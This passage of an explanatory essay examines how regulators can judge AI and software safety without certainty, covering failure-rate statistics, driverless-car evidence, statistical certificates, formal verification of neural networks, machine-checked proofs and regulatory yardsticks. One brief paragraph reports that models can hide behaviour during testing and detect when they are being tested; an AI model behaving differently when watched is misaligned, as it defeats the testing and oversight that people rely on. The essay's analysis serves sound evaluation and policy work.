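That calculation ignores everything else the observer might know, such as that the program has a simple design or that its developer has an excellent record. Littlewood and Strigini show how to include such evidence, but it has to be very strong. If all ten products built with a development method had been reliable enough, their formula would put the chance of success on the next one at 11/12, or about 92%. That leaves an 8% chance that the next product falls short, which is a lot when the aim is one failure in a billion hours. In another of their examples, the target is a median of a million hours before failure, but the developer can test for only 1,000,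 so the observer essentially has to believe the program will meet the target before the test begins.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and simulation now allows far longer tests. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that this had shifted the limits but thought their basic message still held. As tests grow longer, doubts about the simulator and the program that checks the results matter more than the number of tests. They also complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They had never proposed one, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical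 testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate reliability at the highest levels.

### What driverless cars have shown

Fatal road crashes are rare per mile driven. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat that record. It uses the same formula as the chatbot example, with miles in place of conversations. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles shows that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

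They also worked out the distances for injuries and crashes, and for cars that do sometimes fail. All the figures are for 95% confidence:

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20%, if it is about the same as human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
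| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Small improvements take even longer to prove, and showing that cars are just 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

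Google's autonomous fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, just short of the 275 million. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. But Waymo's public figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether it has met the test for deaths. Its comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, while the national death rate covers every kind of road.

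The evidence on less severe harm is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because at 95% confidence a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about eight over that distance.

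These are the company's own figures, though it takes them from crash reports that federal rules require and adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million Waymo miles. The study apparently defines a crash differently, but it also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so their record is little evidence of how safely they would drive on a snowy country lane.

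Waymo got most of this evidence by carrying passengers. If regulators had required 275 million failure-free miles before the first paid trip, Waymo would probably still not have met the requirement. Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale, and suggested pilot schemes as an intermediate step. A regulator could use the confidence bound to decide how large such a scheme should be.

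### A certificate for failure rates

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose a more formal way to turn test results into a regulatory decision. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require risk to be acceptable without setting a numerical limit or a method for checking it. Under their proposal, an authority first decides how often the system may fail and under which operating conditions. The developer then estimates the failure rate by sampling and receives a certificate if the upper bound on the estimate is no higher than the authority's limit.

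The authority's limit is a value judgement, and Levy and Perl want the authority to make that judgement publicly before testing begins. They compare the limit to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some deaths in return for mobility. The operating conditions describe how much an input may vary, for example how much glare or electronic noise a camera's picture may contain.

For the second stage they use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA examines one input at a time. Given a photograph that a car's camera has correctly classified as showing a pedestrian, it works like this:

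1. It makes many random variations of the photograph, all within the approved conditions.
2. It runs each variation through the model and records the highest score that the model gives to any wrong answer, such as "empty road".
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal curve, the familiar bell shape. If they don't, it rescales them with a standard formula and checks again.
4. It uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would be high enough to count as a failure.

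The companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of pedestrian photographs and averages the results. To get the upper bound, it then adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample's average is likely to fall from the true average.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method on an automatic emergency braking system. They set the limit at one failure in a billion operating hours, a figure borrowed from aviation, and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. They weight each condition by how often it occurs, so if scratches affected 1% of driving time, the failure rate with a scratched lens could be 100 times as high as for a constant condition with the same share of the limit. The developer would then run gRoMA for each condition, and a failed test would show which one needed more training data.

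The paper calls this a "structured proof-of-concept". It gives no measurements, such as the number of photographs tested or the failure rate the tools found. It therefore shows how a regulator might organise the work, but not that any braking system could pass.

### Is the bound as firm as it sounds?

Levy and Perl say the tools compute a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the true failure rate. The bound is auditable because someone else could repeat the calculation, but "definitive" is too strong.

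The normal curve is the weakest part. A failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a point about six standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread) above the average score. In a sample of 1,000 variations, the highest score is typically only a little over three standard deviations above the average, so the tool has to assume that the curve keeps the same shape well beyond any score it has seen. The check in step 3 can't confirm this, because there are no scores that far from the average to check. The failure rate is also very sensitive to small errors in the estimated spread, and would be about 25 times as high if the true spread were 10% wider than the estimate.

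Earlier experiments with RoMA are encouraging, but they involved much more common failures. Its estimates for a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions were within 1% of an exact calculation and took minutes instead of hours. In a test of a language model with random typing errors, it estimated that the model would withstand the errors 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. That accuracy is excellent for most purposes, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

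In that test of typing errors, the scores often failed to follow a normal curve even after rescaling, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is then lost. One of their remedies is to redefine the approved conditions until the scores fit the curve. A regulator should be wary of this, because the certificate might then cover the conditions that produce a normal curve and leave out the typing errors that customers make.

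Hoeffding's inequality has the opposite problem. The margin it adds is √(ln(1/α) / 2n), where n is the number of photographs and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 99% confidence, 1,000 photographs give a margin of 4.8 percentage points, and 10,000 give 1.5. The formula has to work for any set of scores between 0 and 1, so it doesn't account for failures being rare.

Levy and Perl say that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give it for their own example. Even if their limit of one in a billion applied per photograph, the test would need about 2.3 billion billion photographs, which would take some 73,000 years at a million photographs a second. A limit per hour would be stricter still if the camera took several pictures a second and every misread picture counted as a failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is "notoriously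 conservative" and might cause developers to abandon models that are safe enough, but at the limit they chose, no model could pass in any realistic time.

The margin also covers only chance variation in which photographs the tool drew, not errors in the normal curve for each photograph. The final figure can therefore be far too high because of the margin or too low because the curve is wrong, and the two errors don't reliably cancel out.

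The tool also leaves out the model's errors on unaltered photographs. It starts only with photographs that the model classifies correctly, then tests how often variations cause a mistake. If the camera missed one pedestrian in 100 in clear pictures, the calculation would leave out those misses. A regulator would have to measure these ordinary errors separately and add them in.

Levy and Perl deliberately exclude attacks and treat failures as random accidents, as aviation does with faulty parts. Suppose one variation in a billion makes a pedestrian invisible to the camera. Random glare would almost never produce it, but someone who discovered the pattern could print it on a jacket and produce it every time. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. A certificate that covers only accidents is useful for a braking system. It would be much less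 useful for a bank's fraud detector, because criminals will look for the inputs it misses.

The comparison with aviation is shakier than it looks, too. Levy and Perl treat the one-in-a-billion standard as proof that regulators can verify such thresholds for complex systems. But Littlewood and Strigini noted that the requirement for civil aircraft excluded software faults. For software, as they later summarised the rules, regulators asked for a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". (They admit that some people called this a caricature.)

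The tools would be poorly suited to a debt chatbot. RoMA requires a list of possible answers with a score for each, but a chatbot writes free text. The supplier would also have to provide the scores, so a regulator that sees only the answers could not use RoMA.

But the first stage would work without the second. The FCA could publish a limit of one harmful answer in 1,000, describe the customers and questions it covers, and count failures. Showing with 95% confidence that a model meets the limit would take about 3,000 independent tests with no failures. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead would take 1.5 million tests.

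## Why can no test give certainty?

A test gives certainty only if it covers every case. Suppose a lender approves or refuses applicants using a fixed rule based on their answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Someone could try all 1,024 possible sets of answers and know exactly what the rule does. But a 200-word message to a debt chatbot, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, could take about 10^940 forms. Most would be gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

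Some obstacles to certainty follow from logic or mathematics and are permanent. Others are due to cost, and research might remove the rest.

| Obstacle | Where it comes from | Could it go away? |
|---|---|---|
| An untested message may get a worse answer than the tested ones | Logic | Only if there are few possible inputs |
| No single method can settle every question about every program | Mathematics | No |
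| A proof covers only the requirements and assumptions that someone wrote down | Logic | No, though people can write better ones |
| Rare failures take an enormous number of tests to measure | Cost | Partly, as testing gets cheaper |
| A complete check of a large network can take impossibly long | Cost | Partly, with better tools |
| Customers and models change after the test | Cost of testing again | Partly |
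| Nobody has a theory that predicts how a model will answer a new question | Gap in knowledge | Perhaps |

### Do crash tests and drug trials work differently?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators can't test AI the way they test cars and drugs. American rules require a crash test at 35 miles an hour. A car that protects its passengers at that speed should also protect them at 20, because it loses speed less violently and, by Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), the force is smaller. Drug trials also rest on theory. Pharmacologists expect a patient's weight to affect how a drug works, so they choose trial patients with that in mind, and doctors can then work out doses for people who weren't in the trial.

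No comparable theory exists for deep learning, the technique behind chatbots and most image recognition. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model gives good answers, and the model may come to rely on any pattern that helps. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine testing whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. The test has six requests, and the three dangerous ones all contain the word "help", while the safe ones don't. A toy that refused only the requests containing "help" would get a perfect score, but it would still give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked without using that word. Real models have taken similar shortcuts. For example, some that answer questions about pictures tended to say "yes" whenever a question contained "Do you see a".

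A pollster can estimate how a country will vote from a random sample, without a theory of why people vote as they do. Likewise, testers can use 3,000 conversations drawn at random from a bank's real traffic to put a limit on its chatbot's failure rate, even if nobody understands the model. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave in future. The toy's six requests were written by hand and had a coincidental pattern in their wording. A large random sample of children's requests would probably include dangerous ones without the word "help", and the toy would fail the test.

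The paper partly anticipates this reply. It warns that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a benchmark end up with a model that suits the benchmark, even if the questions are secret. That is a good reason not to reuse test questions, but a regulator can draw new ones each time. Gadi Perl, who co-wrote the paper, later worked with Levy on the proposal for statistical certificates, so he evidently sees some use in sampling.

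Regulators also approve drugs without knowing how they work. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still don't know exactly how it steadies mood. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that approved drugs can have unexplained side effects, and say regulators use the best causal theory available at the time. But doctors' confidence in lithium comes mainly from seeing what happened to patients who took it.

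Even though all crashes follow the same physics, a car that does well in one crash test does not always do well in a different kind of crash. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began testing what happens when only the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Nearly all new cars did well in the older frontal tests, but only three of the first 11 models got an acceptable rating or better in the new one.

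Despite the objections, a causal theory has one large advantage over a sample. Newton's law applies to speeds that nobody has tested, while a random sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. A drug trial stays useful for a long time because human bodies change little from year to year. A chatbot's customers may change within months, and the chatbot itself may change overnight, so a test of it may become outdated much sooner.

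Interpretability research, which tries to work out how models reach their answers, might eventually supply something like a causal theory. Researchers publish thousands of papers a year on it, but Stanovsky and colleagues judge that it still falls well short of what a regulator would need for a guarantee. They also considered training a small model to imitate a large one, but the small model usually performs worse and is still too complicated to understand.

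### When the customers or the model change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases tested and the cases that arise in use. Suppose the debt chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.05% of customers who write in full sentences and 2% of those who write in fragments. If 1% of customers write in fragments, the overall rate is about 0.07%, or 1,400 harmful answers in two million conversations. Then a recession brings in many people who type on their phones, and the share who write in fragments rises to 20%. The rate rises to 0.44%, or 8,800 harmful answers in the same number of conversations, even though the chatbot has not changed. The bank's test result was correct for the earlier mix of customers, but it understates the current rate.

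A model can perform much worse in one setting than in another. Epic, an American medical records company, had reported that its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and reported in 2021 that it did so 63% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. It also missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Some of the gap may be due to a different definition of sepsis rather than different patients, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have been badly misled either way.

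An update to a model can invalidate a test result even if the customers stay the same. In March and June 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same set of questions about whether numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. Current models would answer the questions easily. But anyone who had approved a product in spring 2023 because of GPT-4's arithmetic would have been relying on an outdated result by summer, even though the model's name had not changed.

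Testing is also better at finding a fault than at ruling one out, according to *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the European think tank CFG. ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days, and over time people found inputs that its developers had never thought to try. When two researchers asked it to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", it gave them a definition of "distribute". CFG notes that the British government's testing institute has said it will not designate any AI system as "safe".

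A model can also have hidden behaviour that never appears during testing, and some models show signs of detecting when they are being tested. Both weaken the assumption behind all sampling that the model will behave with customers as it did in testing.

### Proving something about every input

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of sampling to show that a network meets a requirement for every input in a stated range, including the infinitely many that nobody will test.

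The best-known early example is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's computer. They tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks that needed less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network can behave differently on inputs that fall between the tested ones, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out in *Reluplex* to prove what the networks would do.

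Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, then passes on the sum if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. If the units passing on zero were known, the rest of the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve easily. But each unit can be in either state, so 300 units have 2^300 possible combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

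Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids going through them all. To check a requirement, it looks for an input that would break it:

1. It writes the network and the opposite of the requirement as a set of equations and limits.
2. It looks for a solution, and at first allows some ReLUs to have values that a real ReLU could not have.
3. It corrects these values one at a time.
4. If it has to keep correcting the same ReLU, it splits the problem in two, with the unit switched on in one half and off in the other.
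5. If it finds a solution, that input breaks the requirement. If it can show that no solution exists, it has proved the requirement.

Often, after splitting on about a tenth of the units, the program could work out the state of all the others.

Reluplex proved that 42 networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It proved another requirement for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing, but ran out of time on four. It also found a fault in one network, which should have advised either "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn in certain conditions but did neither for one input.

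The most instructive result for a regulator may be that 35 networks broke a requirement that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. They broke it because they strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The engineers later decided that this was acceptable, so although the proof had worked, the requirement was stricter than necessary.

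### How large a network can the tools check?

Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. The 2026 round set 3,618 problems involving 553 networks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The drone networks are still among them, alongside much larger ones:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
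|---|---|---|
| Classifier for sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Drone collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers, which classify pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Generator of road scenes, with a second network that judges them | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The list gives the problems that the organisers set, and a tool may have run out of time on any of them. Only 18 of the problems use the largest network. A language model with a trillion parameters (essentially its weights), a size that some open models had reached by 2025, would be about 7,000 times as large as that network.

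Of the networks in the table, the vision transformers are the most similar to a chatbot's model, since both use a design called a transformer. The team that proposed them made them unusually shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The tools have to show that a network gives a small picture the same label after any change of up to 1/255 of the full range in each colour value. The two networks label only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly, and a proof that a label stays the same doesn't show that it was right.

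The comparable claim for the debt chatbot would be that a few spelling mistakes never change its advice. That would be worth knowing, but this kind of verification requires the model's weights, as Levy and Perl point out, and a bank that rents its model doesn't have them.

Rounding in computer arithmetic is a smaller source of uncertainty. Many tools treat a network's calculations as exact, but real computers round numbers. A result very close to the limit can therefore change with the software or the order of the calculations. Ladner and colleagues used one fixed version of the software to check the faults that the tools reported, but they acknowledge that borderline cases remain. A product certified on one type of computer might need another check before it runs on a different one.

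The tools may improve quickly. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool. But faster programming alone would not be enough to get from 138 million parameters to a trillion, because the difficulty can grow much faster than the network's size.

### What does mathematics rule out?

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute, such as never returning a negative number. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property. Writers on AI sometimes cite Rice's theorem as evidence that nobody can verify AI, but the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program has a given property.

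The drone networks also belong to a much simpler class than programs in general. Each performs a fixed number of steps and then stops, and a checker could in principle go through all the on-and-off combinations of its units. The type of question that Katz and colleagues asked about these networks is therefore decidable, meaning that a method exists that always gets the right answer eventually, but it can take a very long time.

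Given a ReLU network and a set of linear limits on its inputs and outputs, a checker has to decide whether any permitted input leads to an output within the limits. Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed answer by running the network on the input, but the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose answers are quick to check.

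They proved the second part by turning a famous puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, and asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, a ReLU can calculate whether a condition with alternatives q₁, q₂ and q₃ holds:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

For each condition, the network computes 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is, then adds up the results. With 50 conditions, the network can output 50 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

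Most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly verify every model, but nobody has proved it. This is the P versus NP question. Stanovsky and colleagues write that verifying even a simple property, such as whether a language model always starts sentences with a capital letter, would take a major breakthrough on that question. Their claim holds for a method that works quickly on every model. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, though, and a particular network may be easy to verify, as most of the drone networks were.

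In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm takes time that grows more slowly than that, though still much faster than any polynomial such as n² or n³. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another such algorithm, which an internal Claude model found.

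Despite the refutation, 3-SAT and checking ReLU networks are still NP-complete, and P versus NP remains open. The theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Translating them into 3-SAT creates so many extra variables that the gain disappears. Translating a network's arithmetic probably has the same effect.

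In any case, the algorithm has no practical use at present. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a puzzle that large. The method therefore leaves a regulator no better able to verify a bank's model than before October.

### Can a proof cover the world?

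In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that aims to prove things about what AI does in the world as well as about networks. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would describe what a given sequence could do to people. The machine would make the sequence only with a proof that the risk of harm was below a set limit.

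One argument for proof over testing is that someone who wants to misuse a system will look for the one input that the testers missed, and a proof that covers every input leaves none to find. People can also check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, which matters if the author is an AI more capable than they are. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. The case became stronger in one respect in 2026, because AI can now write proofs far longer than any human team could.

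The main objection is that a proof applies only to a model of the world. If the description of the human body leaves out the way a new virus enters a cell, people still fall ill even though the proof about the DNA machine is valid. Biologists are a long way from a complete description of the body. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simplified bacterial cell was a notable achievement.

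Engineers who use formal methods already work within this limit. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, they checked part of its landing system's design for every permitted input. The check could find design errors but could not cover the weather or a faulty transistor.

Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178, the industry's main standard. That is consistent with the two 737 MAX crashes only if one blames MCAS's specification rather than its program. Given the faulty sensor data, MCAS did broadly what its designers had intended, so proving that the program met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

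Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can fairly reply that they don't need a perfect world model, because a guarantee can take the form of an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the model can allow for uncertainty. But someone then has to find out how well the model matches reality, which means collecting data and dealing with distribution shift again. The result would be a valuable estimate, like an engineer's estimate of the load a bridge can carry, but not a guarantee.

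The approach looks most promising when the proof depends on few assumptions about the world. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent make payments, and ordinary code blocks any payment that would take the day's total above £500. Programmers could prove that the code enforces the limit whatever the agent tries to do, without having to understand the agent or predict the customer's behaviour. The proof would guarantee a limit on how much bad payments could cost in a day, but it would not show that any payment was sensible.

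### Outputs that a computer can check completely

In mathematics, a computer can check some AI outputs completely. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could have read it all, but one day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared it correct.

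Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four checks behind that decision:

1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
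3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The computing needed to check the proof was manageable. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the proof compiled and that one independent checker checked all of it in under half an hour.

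The checkers examined the proof and not the model, so they did not need to know how the AI found it or how often the AI makes mistakes. The proof would be just as good if the AI had produced a thousand bad ones first, and neither distribution shift nor an update to the model can invalidate the result.

Proof checkers are programs too and can have faults. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes bugs that people using AI found that year in Lean's core and in other checkers. Breitner responded by building a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That proof assumes the standard foundations of mathematics, and someone still has to trust the computer that runs the checker, so a tiny doubt remains.

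People also have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed the checks could easily have assumed so.

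### Why advice has no complete specification

A woman who has missed two credit card payments might ask an AI model which bill to pay first. Nobody could state her problem in precise terms that everyone accepts, as mathematicians have done for the Riemann hypothesis. The right answer depends partly on facts missing from the conversation, such as whether her employer will restore her hours, and also on what she values. She might prefer to keep her car and stay in debt for longer, and a program cannot prove her wrong.

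What happens later doesn't settle whether the output was right either. Suppose the chest pain app tells a man with mild symptoms that he can wait to see his doctor, and he has a heart attack that night. The advice may have been negligent, or it may have been reasonable if only one in several thousand patients with his symptoms has a heart attack. Deciding which requires someone to judge how many unnecessary hospital visits are worth accepting to prevent one death. Someone has to make that judgement before a specification can record it, because it can't be derived by proof.

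A bank could try to write a long list of requirements for its chatbot, such as quoting the correct interest rate, mentioning free debt advice and never recommending borrowing to pay a bill. Each complaint would reveal something missing from the list, and some additions would conflict with earlier ones. For example, borrowing at 5% to repay a debt at 30% can be good advice. Lawmakers use phrases like "due consideration" partly because they know they can't foresee every case.

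Parts of the advice can still be checked as strictly as a proof. Ordinary code can take the interest rate from the customer's contract and put it into the reply, so the chatbot never has to supply the figure. Code can also check that the instalments in a repayment plan add up to the debt and don't exceed the income she has reported. A bank could let the chatbot offer only plans that had passed these checks. The chatbot would be less flexible, but it could not give certain bad answers, however a customer worded her message. A person would still have to judge whether she needed a debt adviser instead of a plan.

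## How can a regulator decide without certainty?

A regulator without certainty can approve a system that turns out to be harmful, or refuse one that would have helped people. Collecting more evidence makes both mistakes less likely, but in the meantime people go without the system or keep using something worse.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose a regulator puts the probability that a system is harmful at p. Approving a harmful system would do damage H, and refusing a good one would lose a benefit B. On average, approval does more good than harm if p × H is less than (1 − p) × B, or equivalently if p is below B / (B + H). If a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, the regulator should approve only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it can approve whenever the system is more likely to help than to harm.

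A tool that drafts a bank's internal memos is probably close to the second case, since a bad memo does little harm. An app that tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital may be well beyond the first. No regulator knows these numbers precisely, but even rough estimates show why the same test result can justify approving one product and refusing another. The regulator can also change the numbers. If it limits the app to a few thousand people at first and can withdraw it within a day, a wrong approval does much less harm, so the regulator needs less evidence to approve the app.

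Regulators usually feel more pressure over harm from products they approve than over harm from refusing useful ones. A patient harmed by an approved app can go to a newspaper, while a patient whom a refused app would have saved never finds out. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state road safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause, which exceed 30,000 a year in the United States. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled hundreds of possible futures for road travel. They found that allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver nearly always saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. That result depends on the public still accepting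 the cars after early crashes.

### Three yardsticks

A regulator also has to decide how safe a system must be. It could set a maximum failure rate, require the system to do at least as well as a competent human, or require the firm to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. British workplace safety law has long used the last standard, under which a firm must adopt a safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

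Suppose the FCA allows debt chatbots to give harmful answers in at most 1% of conversations. Human debt advisers do so in 1.5% and a bank's chatbot in 0.8%, so the chatbot passes both the fixed limit and the comparison with humans. Suppose also that a £50,000 filter would halve the chatbot's rate. At two million conversations a year, the filter would prevent 8,000 harmful answers in its first year, at about £6 each. The bank would have to install it only under the third yardstick.

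A fixed limit on the rate of harmful answers is the easiest standard to test, but a chatbot that gave them 1.2% of the time would fail, and its customers might go back to human advisers who do worse. Comparing the chatbot with human advisers avoids this, but lets a firm stop improving it once it matches them. Requiring firms to make it as safe as is reasonably practicable keeps them under pressure to improve, but they can't be sure in advance that they have done enough. This standard also sets no minimum level of safety, so a dangerous product could pass if nobody could make it safer at a reasonable cost.

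Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines the approaches. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as generally unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, it considers whether further safeguards are worth the cost. AI regulators could do something similar, using human performance to help set the upper limit. This would be more complicated than applying a single number, but it would avoid the worst result of each approach.

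### The careful and competent driver

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must publish a statement of safety principles and use it when they decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer than they would have been without the vehicles. The second aim matters because robotaxis that meet the first could still increase the number of crashes if their passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

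The phrase resembles the British test for careless driving, under which courts ask whether someone drove worse than a competent and careful driver would have. Many people fall short of that standard at times, and average crash figures include drivers who are drunk, asleep or reading their phones, so a car that only beats the average might not meet it. Much of the detail was unsettled in July 2026, when Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, wrote that secondary legislation and guidance were still to come.

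The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a similar standard in June 2026. It approved two sets of rules, one that countries including the United States and China can write into their own law, and another for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The second set cannot take effect before late January 2027. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026. That is much later than UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) suggested when it reported that entry into force was expected in about a month. Guidance on interpreting both sets is still a draft, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists for possible adoption in March.

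Neither set defines a competent driver by a single number. A proposed amendment to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they define and apply the standard, without presuming that any approach is better than another. One approach is to model a reference driver. An earlier UN rule, written in 2020 for automated lane-keeping on motorways, gave such a driver 0.4 seconds to notice a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking hard. At 30 miles an hour, that driver would need about 27 metres to stop. By this measure, a car would fail if it hit a pedestrian who stepped out 40 metres ahead, but might not if the pedestrian stepped out 15 metres ahead.

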